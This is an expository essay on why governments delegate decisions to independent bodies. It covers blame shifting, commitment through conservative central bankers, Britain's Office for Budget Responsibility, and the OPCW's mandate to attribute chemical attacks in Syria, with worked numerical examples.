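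The researchers had predicted this difference. An independent body is legally responsible for its decisions, so critics can plausibly blame it and have trouble blaming the government instead. A foreign coast guard or a private firm gets less attention, because journalists and opposition parties mostly watch their own government and the bodies it created. On this reasoning, a government that delegates to a domestic regulator or a central bank should expect the blame to move to that body more than to disappear. The Zurich experiment is consistent with this. The Cs took about 5.0 points in total from A and B when A chose the unfair split and 5.3 when B did, so nearly all the change was in who lost the points.

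The newspaper evidence has serious limits. The study compares earlier periods with later ones, and both crises were easing, which alone could explain why newspapers printed fewer accusations about the border. The researchers reply that an easing crisis should also have reduced statements about the euro. That partly answers the objection, but press interest in the two crises may have faded at different rates. The study also covers the press of only three countries and one British paper, and leaves out Greece and Italy, where the policies arguably mattered most.

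A further problem with the euro case is that the European Central Bank announced its own programme, with at least tacit consent from governments. No government formally handed over anything, so this wasn't delegation by Thatcher and Stone Sweet's definition. It is closer to a body stretching its existing powers. The figures therefore show that an independent body attracts blame when it acts, but not whether a government can produce the same result by deliberately assigning it a task.

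### Whether voters follow

Voters may not share the accusations that politicians, economists and journalists make in newspapers. In the summer of 2024, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues asked 1,724 people in Germany to choose between invented political parties. They randomly varied whether a party was in government, whether taxpayers had just rescued a bank, and how much authority the EU had over bank supervision.

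Two drafts of this work, written within three months of each other, reached opposite conclusions about whether EU bank supervision shifts blame away from governments. The January draft, *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* (Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues, 2025), reported that governing parties lost between 12 and 18 percent of public support because of a bank rescue, and that they lost more if the EU dominated supervision. It found no group of voters among whom delegation helped the government. The April draft, *Blame Attribution and Blame Shifting to International Organizations* (Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues, 2025), put the loss at 18 percent and reported that EU involvement in supervision won back 11 percent. The January draft also reported that EU supervision especially harmed left-wing governments, whereas the April draft reported that blame shifts especially well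 for them.

The comparisons may differ, since the EU can be involved in supervision without dominating it. But the data come from the same participants. A result that changes direction when the same team reanalyses the same survey deserves little weight, and the encouraging figure from April shouldn't count for more just because it came later.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in trouble on condition that they make unpopular reforms. In *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?*, Abouharb, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested the common claim that governments welcome these conditions because they can blame the IMF. The researchers recruited 1,946 Kenyans through Facebook while Kenya was under an IMF programme. Each participant read one of three invented newspaper articles about tax increases and spending cuts. The first only described the reforms, the second said the IMF had left the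 government little choice, and the third added that the opposition blamed the government.

Reading that the Fund was responsible made people blame it considerably more, but they blamed President William Ruto as much as before on a scale from 0 to 10. Support for him rose very little, by 7 to 10 percent of a standard deviation. That gain shrank by almost half and was no longer statistically significant when the article included the opposition's reply.

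When Abouharb and colleagues made participants choose between blaming Ruto and blaming the Fund, blame on Ruto did fall, by 12 to 20 percent depending on the estimate. But the way researchers ask about blame can make it appear to shift. People who must pick one culprit can't also blame the president if they pick the Fund, whereas many blame both when they can rate each separately. The Zurich experiment has a mild version of this problem, because a player in role C who took all seven points from B had none left to take from A.

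### Delegating is different from making excuses

Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, seem at first to contradict the idea that leaders benefit from shifting blame. Their survey experiments in the United States described real and invented crises and randomly varied whether the elected executive accepted responsibility, blamed others or did neither. Executives who accepted responsibility kept more public support than those who blamed others. Blaming others either had no effect on executives' ratings or made them worse, even after accounting for the severity of the crisis and party loyalty. Accepting blame worked mainly by making the executive look like a better leader.

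Both results can hold, because delegation changes who made a decision, while deflection is what a politician says after it has gone wrong. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, A never makes an excuse, and the Cs see that B chose. The experiments also measure different things. A voter may accept that a regulator caused the problem, and so blame the minister less for it, yet think worse of a minister who says so on television. A government that wants to avoid blame would then do best to delegate beforehand and let others conclude that the regulator is responsible.

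Many governments seem to understand that blaming the International Monetary Fund hurts their credibility and endangers cooperation they may need. Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim (2025), in *Perfect Scapegoats?*, collected more than 800 statements about the Fund by heads of government in countries that borrowed heavily from it. These leaders often blamed the Fund, but defended it more often. The governments most likely to blame it were those that expected politically damaging opposition at home, while those that relied heavily on international cooperation tended to defend it.

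Delegating only the announcement of a decision can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott ran a game in which either the decision maker or a spokesperson told recipients how much money they would get. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily for unfair decisions announced by the spokesperson than for those announced by the decision maker.

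Claiming to have delegated a task may not protect a minister from blame if nobody did it. During the fall of Kabul in 2021, the British foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, was on holiday in Crete when officials advised him to ring Afghanistan's foreign minister. Raab afterwards said that he had left this to a junior minister, but the call never took place. Mitchell recounts in *Principals, agents, and passing the buck* that Raab also blamed the intelligence services, although his own department had warned of a rapid Taliban advance. The prime minister replaced him within weeks.

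### When blame moves

Delegation can only move blame that people would otherwise place on the government. In the German survey, Sadeh and colleagues argue that supporters of the governing party, people who trust banks and well-informed people don't hold the government responsible for a bank rescue, so delegating doesn't reduce the blame from these groups. A government should gain most on matters where voters expect it to be in charge, and among voters who don't already support it.

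Delegation also moves blame only if people can see that somebody else decided. In *No place to hide*, Zangl, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues argue that responsibility isn't always unclear, even in an organisation as complex as the EU. Many other scholars assume that complicated institutions help governments by confusing voters. Zangl and colleagues expect the organisation itself to become the main target only when it acts but performs badly, because then it is hard to tell who was at fault. When it fails to act, critics can more easily name the member states responsible. A minister who keeps an obvious role, such as setting the budget in Normaltown, also remains easy to name.

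The body's decision also has to be final, as MPs found with their pay. As long as a government can overrule the body, its opponents can blame it for not doing so, and the Kenyan results suggest that an opposition which answers back can cancel almost half of the government's already small gain. To get rid of the blame, a government therefore has to really give up the final say, as it would if it wanted to bind itself.

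## Delegating to bind future governments

Politicians who delegate to avoid blame would gladly keep a decision that voters liked. A government that delegates to bind itself is trying to make its promises believable. People won't believe a promise now if they can see that the government or its successor will later want to break it. Most work on this problem starts from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the source of the flood-plain example.

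### Why sensible governments break good promises

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the government, at every date, does what is best from then on and takes what people have already done as given. But people made their earlier decisions partly by guessing what the government would do later, so a government that takes those decisions as given ignores how its own predictable behaviour shaped them. Consistent policy is the best policy only in special cases, where people's early decisions don't depend on what they expect from the government or where changing those decisions wouldn't matter.

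Kydland and Prescott use patents as one example. Once a drug has been invented, the public gains if any factory may copy it, so a government that decided afresh each year would always cancel the patent. Inventors would expect this and invent less. Hardly anyone proposes running patent policy this way, and Kydland and Prescott ask why people think it reasonable for inflation.

The problem can arise even when politicians are neither greedy nor foolish. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society where every household has the same tastes. According to Kydland and Prescott, even a government that weighs the entire future can go wrong, because nothing makes later policymakers take into account how the expectation of their choices affected decisions people made years before.

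### The inflation example in numbers

In 1983 the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon turned the inflation case into a model that textbooks still use. The government dislikes inflation but wants the economy to produce more than it normally does. Its loss in a year is

π² + λ(x − k)².

Here π is inflation in percent, and the ideal rate is zero. Output, x, is the percentage by which production exceeds its normal level, and k is how far above normal the government would like it to be. The weight λ is how much the government cares about missing its output target compared with missing its inflation target. Output depends on surprise:

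x = a(π − πᵉ),

where πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, and a is the extra output that each point of unexpected inflation brings. Firms produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because they are still paying the old wages.

Let a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, and suppose the government has promised zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps its promise, its loss is 0 + 0.5 × 16 = 8. If it instead chooses inflation of 1.33 percent, output rises by 1.33 percent and the loss falls to 5.33. People can work this out too, so they won't expect zero. If they expect 1 percent, the government's best choice is 1.67 percent. The government has no reason to surprise them only when they expect 2 percent (λ × a × k), because a little more inflation would then hurt as much as the extra output would help.

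| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| The government is free to choose and people know it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| People disbelieve the promise but the government keeps it | 2 | 0 | −2 | 18 |

A government that can commit itself therefore has a loss of 8, and one that is free to choose has a loss of 12. Output is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap between actual and expected inflation, which is zero when people guess correctly. The free government therefore has 2 percent inflation but no extra output. Promising low inflation and keeping the promise wouldn't solve the problem, because if nobody believes the promise, keeping it causes a recession.

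Barro and Gordon also showed that concern for its reputation can help hold a government to its promise. Suppose people who have been fooled once expect 2 percent inflation the following year. Breaking the promise then gains the government 2.67 this year but loses it 4 next year, so it will keep its word if it gives next year's losses at least two-thirds as much weight as this year's. A government that expects to lose an election in between may give them no weight at all. Majone (2000), in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, argues more generally that elected politicians in democracies have short horizons and no good way to commit themselves to long-term policies, because they hold power for a limited time and a new majority may legitimately undo what they did.

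### Hiring somebody who disagrees with you

Kydland and Prescott wanted monetary and fiscal policy to follow rules. They suggested, for instance, that Congress might legislate rules that would take effect only after two years, which would make surprises almost impossible. In a 1985 paper, Kenneth Rogoff argued instead that a government should give monetary policy to a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

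This banker faces a weaker form of the same temptation. With a λ of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the banker would choose inflation of 0.4 percent, and people would expect that. Measured by the government's own λ, the loss is then 8.16, nearly as low as under a binding promise. *A Graphical Exposition of the Inconsistency of Optimal Monetary Plans* (Steindl, 2006) also shows geometrically that a conservative banker comes close to the result of a monetary rule.

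It might seem that the ideal banker would care about nothing but inflation. Rogoff's answer was that economies suffer shocks, and somebody has to respond to them. Suppose that after people have agreed their wages, a shock typically moves output up or down by about 2 percent (a variance of 4), and that whoever is in charge sees it before setting inflation. The average losses, again by the government's own measure, are these:

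| Who sets inflation | Weight on output (λ) | Average inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 0.5 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| A conservative banker | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9.8 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

A central banker who cares only about inflation keeps it at zero but does nothing to soften recessions. The best choice is someone who cares more about inflation than the government does but still tries to soften recessions.

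Majone extends this reasoning to regulators. Governments often choose agency heads who are personally committed to clean air, competition or consumer protection, and therefore care more about the agency's legal objectives than the government or the typical voter does. *Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) distinguishes two relationships that people tend to confuse. A government that is short of time or knowledge wants an agent, who does what it would have done itself, while one that wants people to believe its promises needs a trustee, who is valuable because he need not follow its wishes. People would rightly expect a delegate who shared all the government's preferences to give in to the same temptations.

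With a trustee, then, the government wants some of what economists call agency loss. Vetoes, close monitoring and easy dismissal would make an agent more useful, but they would defeat the purpose of appointing a trustee. A government also can't assume that a good trustee for one task will be good for another, because a central banker who is stricter than ministers about inflation may be no stricter than they are about bank lending.

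### Taking the power back

Bennett McCallum made the best-known objection in 1995. Some economists had proposed contracts under which governments would cut central bankers' pay if inflation rose. McCallum replied that the government has to enforce the contract, and won't want to enforce it in a year when it would like a burst of inflation. The contract therefore only moves the problem from the bank to the government. The same objection applies to Rogoff's banker if the government can dismiss the banker or repeal the law.

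The usual reply is that openly taking the power back hurts the government. In the example, a government gains 2.67 by breaking a promise that people believe, so delegation holds if the embarrassment, lost parliamentary time and higher interest rates would outweigh that gain. Publicity also helps, because inflation raises output only if it is unexpected, and people who watch a repeal bill go through parliament will expect inflation before it arrives. The government would then have a loss of 12 instead of 5.33. This works less well if workers have signed long wage agreements, because they can't adjust their wages even if they follow the news.

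Delegation commits future governments only to the extent that it is hard to reverse, which depends heavily on the law. A new majority can repeal an ordinary statute, and Majone notes that no legislature can bind its successor. The independence of the European Central Bank rests on a treaty, which, with minor exceptions, the member states can amend only unanimously. McCallum's objection therefore has little force against the bank, but considerable force against a regulator created by ordinary statute.

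But a very high penalty for overruling an independent body isn't always desirable. Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that a government may do best with a conservative central banker whom it can overrule if it accepts a penalty. Suppose the banker cares only about inflation, people expect none, and the penalty adds 10 to the government's loss. In an ordinary year, stepping in would reduce that loss by only 2.67 before the penalty, so the government stays out. If a shock then cuts output by 6 percent, the government would prefer inflation of 3.33 percent, and stepping in would reduce its loss by 16.67 before the penalty. Anticipating this, the banker allows inflation of about 0.75 percent, just enough that the government no longer gains by intervening.

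In Lohmann's model the government never uses its power to overrule the central bank, but the power changes what the bank does in bad years. The number of times a government has overruled an independent body is therefore a poor measure of the government's influence over it. The British Treasury has a power of this kind under the *Bank of England Act 1998*. It may direct the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but only through an order that it lays before Parliament.

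### Which new tasks the motive favours

If governments delegate to bind their successors, they should delegate tasks where a promise is valuable if people believe it but tempting to break. Majone's example is public utilities. Once a water company has laid its pipes, it can't move them elsewhere, so politicians can please customers by holding prices below cost. Companies foresee this and build too little. Some economic historians think American states created utility commissions because investors didn't trust the cities that had regulated utilities until then. Governments may also agree with each other to fine polluters heavily and then go easy on factories in their own countries. Majone thinks they gave environmental powers to European institutions partly to make such agreements believable.

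Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* adds bank regulation and taxes to the list. A government wants banks to believe that it will let them fail, but when a large bank is failing, the government would rather rescue it. Central banks that took on responsibility for financial stability after 2008 accepted similar commitments.

Commitment problems are old, but delegation spread only recently. Majone argues that governments used to rely more on coercion. They could, with some difficulty, force a policy nobody believed in on their own citizens, but not on foreign governments and investors, who now matter more. Newer kinds of regulation also work by changing what millions of people expect. His explanation is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

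An existing independent body is attractive to a government looking for a trustee because it already has legal protections that are hard to remove, and a new task can share them. But adding a task can also make the body less secure. Suppose a government would lose 4 by abolishing a body's independence and gain 2.67 by breaking the promise the body guards. The loss is larger, so the government has no reason to abolish it. If the government gives the body a second promise that is just as tempting to break, and one repeal would undo both, the gain from repeal rises to 5.33 and exceeds the loss. If the second task brings the body new defenders, the loss from repeal also rises, and it may or may not exceed the gain.

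### Why the motive also keeps remits narrow

A commitment works only if people can tell when a policymaker has broken it, which is why Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules. People can easily check an inflation target of 2 percent, but not a duty to promote inflation control, employment, green investment and regional balance, because an independent body could justify almost any decision by citing one of those goals.

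Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole gave a second reason in 1999. The officials in their model, like Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat, want outsiders to think they are capable, but outsiders see only results, which also depend on effort and luck. Suppose ability and luck vary equally and the same ability serves every task. If an official has one task, outsiders credit half of any unexpectedly good result to ability. With two tasks, they credit only a third of an unexpectedly good result on either one to ability, because they also judge ability by the other result. With four tasks, they credit only a fifth. As tasks are added, an extra hour on any one of them therefore improves the official's reputation less, and total effort falls.

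The effect depends on the tasks being related. If each task required a separate ability, outsiders would learn nothing about the others from a result on one, and there would be no dilution. But governments seem most likely to give a body new tasks that resemble its old ones. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole also found that vague missions weaken incentives. If outsiders don't know which goal an agency was pursuing, they can't tell whether it failed, so the agency has less reason to try.

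A body with several missions can find it harder to keep a promise, as the European Commission's merger decisions show. Its competition officials recommended blocking the sale of the Canadian aircraft maker De Havilland to a French-Italian consortium. The full Commission votes on such cases, and the commissioner for industrial policy argued that the merger would help European manufacturers compete, but the Commission still blocked the sale. In January 1994, however, the commissioners let three European tube manufacturers merge against the recommendation of their own competition commissioner. German and British competition officials wanted a separate European cartel office that would judge mergers on competition alone. The Commission opposed this, according to Majone, because it feared losing power.

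Majone thinks that new tasks made the European institutions more fragile in general, partly because governments were more willing to assign tasks than to pay for them. In 1987–88, as the single-market programme began, they refused to raise Community spending to 1.4 percent of GDP and allowed 1.2 percent. The commitment motive thus gives a government a reason to delegate another promise, but also a reason not to add tasks to a body that already protects one. A government that takes both reasons seriously will add tasks sparingly, choose ones that outsiders can check, and sometimes create a second body.

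### Britain's fiscal lock

Politicians keep control of budgets, even though budgets contain many promises that are tempting to break. The Resolution Foundation's *The OBR*, a British think tank's submission to a parliamentary inquiry, argues that a government can't delegate fiscal policy, as it can monetary policy, without losing democratic accountability. It can instead announce rules for its own borrowing and have another body judge whether it is keeping them. In Britain this is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts of the economy and the public finances. Until 2010 the Treasury made its own forecasts, and outsiders suspected it of adjusting them to get the result it wanted.

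The OBR has been established in law since 2011. A committee of three runs it, and the government needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss a member, as the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) explains. But until 2024 no law required a chancellor to get a forecast before announcing large tax cuts. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced £46 billion of unfunded tax cuts without a forecast, in what became known as the mini-budget, and government borrowing costs jumped.

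Labour won the July 2024 election and passed the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* within ten weeks. Before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a forecast that includes it. If the Treasury doesn't ask, and the OBR thinks the measure is significant, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce a costing as soon as it reasonably can. The Act came into force on 15 October 2024, according to Ross Martin's *The Budget Responsibility Bill*.

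The Act leaves the threshold to the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which the Treasury writes and the Commons approves. Full Fact's *Have changes to the role of the OBR been set out in law?* reports that the Charter sets it at 1 percent of GDP in any financial year, which was about £28 billion in 2024. Smaller measures count together, even if ministers announce them at different times. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt, and the Charter defines temporary as lasting no more than two years. The explanatory notes to the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* give the pandemic furlough scheme as an example of an exempt measure, and a temporary tax break for business investment in 2023 as an example of one that would not be exempt.

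This exemption resembles Lohmann's arrangement. A government can act without the OBR in a crisis, but it has to explain publicly why it thinks there is one, and the OBR may disagree and publish a report anyway. The Conservative spokesman Gareth Davies worried that judging emergencies would draw the OBR into politics, and said it should be "a referee, not a player", according to Parallel Parliament's *2nd reading* (2024), a record of the debate. His worry was reasonable, because whether a downturn is an emergency is partly a matter of opinion, while anyone can check whether a tax cut exceeds 1 percent of GDP.

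### What the government wanted from it

Ministers presented the bill as a commitment. Darren Jones, who introduced it, said it would "reinforce credibility and trust" by preventing large unfunded promises that had not been independently assessed. The Treasury said in its press release, *Government introduces new Fiscal Lock Law to deliver economic stability*, that "no future Government can sideline" the OBR.

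It is less clear whom the government meant to bind. Labour could have asked for a forecast before every budget without passing a law. Jones named Truss and her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, in his speech, and the threshold was meant to cover plans like theirs, so the Act looks at least partly like an attempt to bind opponents. A more generous reading is that Labour wanted to make its own promise harder to break, because investors had just seen one British government ignore the OBR and couldn't be sure the next wouldn't. The Act also let ministers remind voters of the mini-budget. Ben Zaranko of the Institute for Fiscal Studies called it "a rather theatrical way of promising not to do another mini-Budget", quoted in Tax Journal's *Government’s fiscal lock is welcome but largely performative, says IFS*.

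The Act is partly for show, because it leaves a chancellor free to borrow any amount, provided the OBR has a chance to say what it will cost. Davies called the Act a "forecast lock". A government that breaks the duty faces a critical report but no penalty. A later government can repeal the Act. It can also raise the threshold if it publishes a draft 28 days before laying the change before Parliament and the Commons agrees.

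A chancellor can also change the borrowing rules themselves. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Budget Responsibility Bill Committee Stage and Third Reading debate* (2024) reports that Conservatives proposed amendments to extend the lock to such changes. The Act contains no such clause. That autumn the government adopted a measure of debt that counts more of the state's assets, which gave it more room to borrow for investment.

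Even so, the duty could matter. The Treasury has agreed to give the OBR ten weeks' notice of a full forecast, according to the policy background notes to the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*. A chancellor in Kwarteng's position would have had to slow down or openly break the law, and lenders would have noticed either. The Resolution Foundation cites studies finding that well-monitored fiscal rules lower a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, and calculates that this would save Britain £37–55 billion a year. That calculation applies the lower rate to all of Britain's debt at once, and countries that set up fiscal watchdogs may be thriftier to begin with. The estimate also covers the whole system of rules and watchdog, of which the 2024 duty is a small part.

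### A smaller role and more blame

Parliament soon cut back another of the OBR's duties. The 2011 law required it to judge twice a year whether the government was meeting its fiscal rules. In its November 2025 budget the government said that one assessment a year would be enough. The Treasury Committee's *Changes to OBR legislation* (2026), a letter to the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed out that the law still required two. HM Treasury replied nine days later that it would amend the law through a finance bill already before Parliament, and that the International Monetary Fund had recommended the change. An opposition MP complained in February that the government had removed the second assessment "at a stroke", according to Parallel Parliament's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026). By September the law required only one assessment a year.

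A government with a majority needed only a few months to change a rule that bound it, which would not have surprised McCallum. But it did have to change the law openly, after a committee of MPs reminded it that it couldn't simply stop following the rule. It also had a respectable reason for the change, since fewer assessments mean fewer occasions for last-minute cuts like the £14 billion that Reeves made in March 2025 to stay within her rules. Those cuts left her a margin of £9.9 billion. Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR, told MPs that so small a margin left policy vulnerable to "very small changes" in its forecasts, according to City AM's *OBR chair*.

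The cuts also brought the OBR more criticism, which grew in November. Government sources told Bloomberg that an improved forecast had allowed ministers to drop a plan to breach their manifesto. On budget day outsiders got access to the OBR's forecast before Reeves's speech. Two days later the OBR released a letter showing that its forecasts had barely changed in the period Bloomberg's sources had described. In early December David Miles, one of its three committee members, told MPs that details in the press reports were "damaging", according to City AM's *OBR chief hits out at ‘misconceptions’ in Treasury briefings*. Hughes resigned over the early access, and the Treasury took more than six months to nominate the economist Jonathan Haskel as his successor. The OBR's market-sensitive reports now appear on the government's website.

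The Resolution Foundation links the accident to the breadth of the OBR's remit. No other fiscal watchdog in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has so many responsibilities. The Belgian and Dutch bodies, the only others that make official forecasts, have about two and three times its staff, respectively. Staff with a wide remit may work as hard as ever and still not have time to check the website, which is a more ordinary danger than the one Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole described.

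Some critics blame the design itself. In *headroom on the headroom*, the economics writer Dan Davies (2026) argues that British fiscal policy has been worse since the OBR's creation. The fiscal rules depend on the small difference between two huge numbers, forecast income and forecast spending five years ahead, and that difference varies at random. Ministers therefore find either a "war chest" or a "black hole" every six months, and because day-to-day spending is hard to cut, they start and stop investment projects. The Treasury Committee instead blames the chancellors for leaving themselves such thin margins.

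Both explanations seem partly right. Random swings do little harm to a chancellor with a large margin, but a rule with a precise pass mark gives chancellors a reason to aim just above it. The swings are large. In October 2026 the OBR cut the margin of a new chancellor, John Healey, by more than £8 billion to £15 billion, mainly because of conflict in the Middle East, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). A change of that size would have used up most of the margin Reeves had in March 2025.

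The OBR attracts this blame although it decides nothing about taxes or spending, much as participants in Hill's experiment blamed an agency that had no power. This is convenient for a government that wants to shift blame, but a problem for one that wants to bind its successors. The prospect of objections from voters and lenders deters later governments from weakening the OBR, and politicians who blame it for their cuts make voters less likely to object.

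*Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), a summary of a Treasury Committee report, rejects any fundamental change to the OBR's independence and recommends giving it another task, a ten-year forecast that would sit beside the five-year one and have no bearing on the fiscal rules. Governments could use the longer forecast to show that an investment would eventually pay for itself, though nobody could check this for a long time.

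## Borrowing the credibility of an existing body

Sometimes a government has reached a conclusion, perhaps an honest one, but the people who need to accept it don't trust the government on the subject. It can then borrow credibility by asking a body they already trust for its other work to investigate and decide. This motive differs from that of a government that binds itself because it is worried about what it will do later.

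A government that wants to bind itself needs a body that will be hard to overrule later, so the body's legal protection matters more than its reputation. Even a central bank founded last week could serve this purpose if a treaty protected it. By contrast, a government that wants to borrow credibility needs a body that outsiders already trust. It would gain most of the benefit from the announcement, even if it abolished the body a month later.

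In *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) called a version of this "laundering". An act that would be unacceptable if one state did it to another becomes acceptable when done by an organisation that is, or at least looks, independent. A government that would never let a foreign finance ministry dictate its budget may accept similar conditions from the International Monetary Fund. The word's shady connotation is sometimes fair, because the powerful states behind the organisation may want exactly what they would have wanted on their own. But laundering fails if everybody knows the organisation does whatever one member tells it to.

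### What a body's approval tells outsiders

Powerful states often ask the UN Security Council to approve their use of force, although they could act without it and the Council may refuse. In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson argues that they do so because the Council's approval gives outsiders information. He distinguishes this from commitment, in which states bind themselves, and thinks commitment matters little in a single crisis. The United States could abandon the Council whenever it liked, and did so before invading Iraq in 2003.

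Foreign leaders and foreign publics learn different things from the approval. Leaders understand the military situation well enough but don't know how far the intervening state intends to go. Working through the Council limits that state's options, forces it to bargain, delays it and exposes it to scrutiny. A state with larger ambitions would be less willing to accept these constraints, so leaders are reassured when a state accepts them. Ordinary people know much less about the policy and have little reason to study it, so they judge it by whether the Council approves. In a January 2003 poll that Thompson cites, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

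The Council's approval is informative because its members have different interests. Governments in a coalition of willing states already agree, so others learn very little from their support. Thompson therefore expects a trade-off, in which a more neutral body is more likely to refuse or rewrite a plan but its approval is more valuable.

His main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91. The United States went to the Security Council at every stage after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the Council authorised force in November 1990. American troops made up most of the coalition, and the allied contingents were a military burden. Almost forty countries still sent personnel, and Washington suffered no serious diplomatic setback. Support might have been broad anyway, since Iraq had seized a neighbouring country, but American officials confirmed that they had wanted the UN's political help more than its military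 help.

The Council doesn't take on a new task when it authorises a war, so this isn't delegation in the sense used so far. But the same reasoning applies when governments give an independent body the job of deciding whether an accusation is true.

### Why a new body has less to lend

An example with invented numbers shows how much a record matters. Suppose a government accuses a rival of a secret crime, and foreigners initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the rival did it. They expect the government to make the accusation 90 percent of the time if it is true and 60 percent of the time if it is false. Hearing the accusation therefore raises their belief in the rival's guilt only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent.

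A neutral investigator would make the accusation 80 percent of the time if it were true, since evidence is sometimes missing, and 5 percent of the time if it were false. A biased investigator would behave like the government. If foreigners think there is a probability b that the investigator is biased, an accusation raises their belief to

(0.8 + 0.1b) / (0.85 + 0.65b).

| Who makes the accusation | Probability of bias, according to foreigners | Belief in the rival's guilt afterwards |
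|---|---|---|
| The government itself | 100% | 60% |
| A new body | 50% | 72% |
| A body with a good record | 5% | 91% |

A new body can lend a government some credibility, but much less than an established one can. Borrowing credibility therefore gives a government a more direct reason to prefer an established body than avoiding blame or binding itself does.

A government also takes a larger risk with a neutral investigator, who would clear an innocent rival 95 percent of the time, so a government that knows its accusation is false would rather not ask for an investigation.

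### Naming who used chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. Syria joined the treaty in September 2013 under American and Russian pressure, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. An international operation then removed and destroyed about 1,300 tons of Syrian chemical agents (Meier 2018, *Chemical Weapons Attacks*). The OPCW won the 2013 Nobel Peace Prize.

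Chemical attacks in Syria continued, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council gave the task of identifying those responsible to a joint UN and OPCW investigation, initially for one year, and renewed it once. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia, Syria's ally, called their reports biased and vetoed an extension, so the investigation ended in November 2017.

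Britain then proposed giving the job to the OPCW's own staff, the Technical Secretariat. At a special session in June 2018, the member states voted for this by 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. The text they adopted, the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), required the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators in Syria in cases the joint investigation hadn't reported on. Elsewhere, the director-general could provide experts to help identify the culprits only if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asked for them.

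The member states normally decide by consensus, and Meier writes that they had never before made such a radical change by majority vote. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and passed with 77 percent. If abstentions had counted, it would have received 62 percent and failed. The 82 states that voted for it were fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members. India and South Africa voted against it, along with Russia, China and Iran. Opponents proposed five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes, according to OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018).

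Russia's veto explains why the supporters went outside the Security Council but not why they chose the OPCW. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had set up a body in 2016 to gather evidence of war crimes in Syria. France had also started a partnership of states in January 2018 to name and punish users of chemical weapons. But most of the partners were Western governments that already blamed Syria, so on Thompson's reasoning others would have learned little from their verdict.

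The OPCW had experienced inspectors, certified laboratories around the world and members from every region. Meier calls its investigation reports the "gold standard". Its expertise and reputation are hard to separate, because the inspectors had earned the reputation by doing good work. But the supporters seem to have wanted the reputation too, since they could have hired chemists for the French partnership if they had wanted only expertise.

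The decision also did little to commit anybody, since Britain, France and the United States remained free to punish Syria or leave it alone. They had bombed it in April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma, without waiting for investigators to identify the attacker. Meier expected that OPCW findings might help to justify future strikes and could put pressure on Germany to join them. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* reports Russia's objection that only the Security Council may coerce states and that naming a culprit is part of doing so. Russia thus came close to accusing the West of using the OPCW to make its own coercion look legitimate.

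### Who asked for the power

The Secretariat's own director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, called publicly for the new role a month before the vote. In *Supporting Compliance with and Implementation of the CWC* (Üzümcü 2018), he told an audience in London that the idea that the OPCW doesn't name culprits "needs to be reconsidered" and that nothing in the treaty ruled out naming them.

His speech also gives some support to an agent-side explanation, in which the body itself wants the new task. Member states had by then destroyed 96 percent of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles, so the OPCW was running out of weapons to inspect and had an obvious reason to want other work. Some people thought it would soon need less money, and Üzümcü said it had taken great effort to persuade them that the world needed a stronger organisation.

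The order of events suggests that the push came more from the states than from Üzümcü. On 18 May, a week before his speech, the French-led partnership called for a special session (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). Britain and ten other states made the formal request a few days after the speech, and more than 64 members backed them. Üzümcü would leave office in July, so he had little personal power to gain. He and the governments may have coordinated in private, which would make it difficult to say who persuaded whom. But he couldn't have called the session or changed the remit himself, and the states that could do so wanted to.

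His successor, Fernando Arias, read the same decision narrowly. In November 2025 several governments brought up the OPCW's role in identifying perpetrators outside Syria. According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), Arias replied that universal authority to name them had been "out of the question" in 2018 and that member states would have to decide on any further investigations case by case. The decision referred approvingly to "universal attribution", which a director who wanted as much power as possible could have emphasized.

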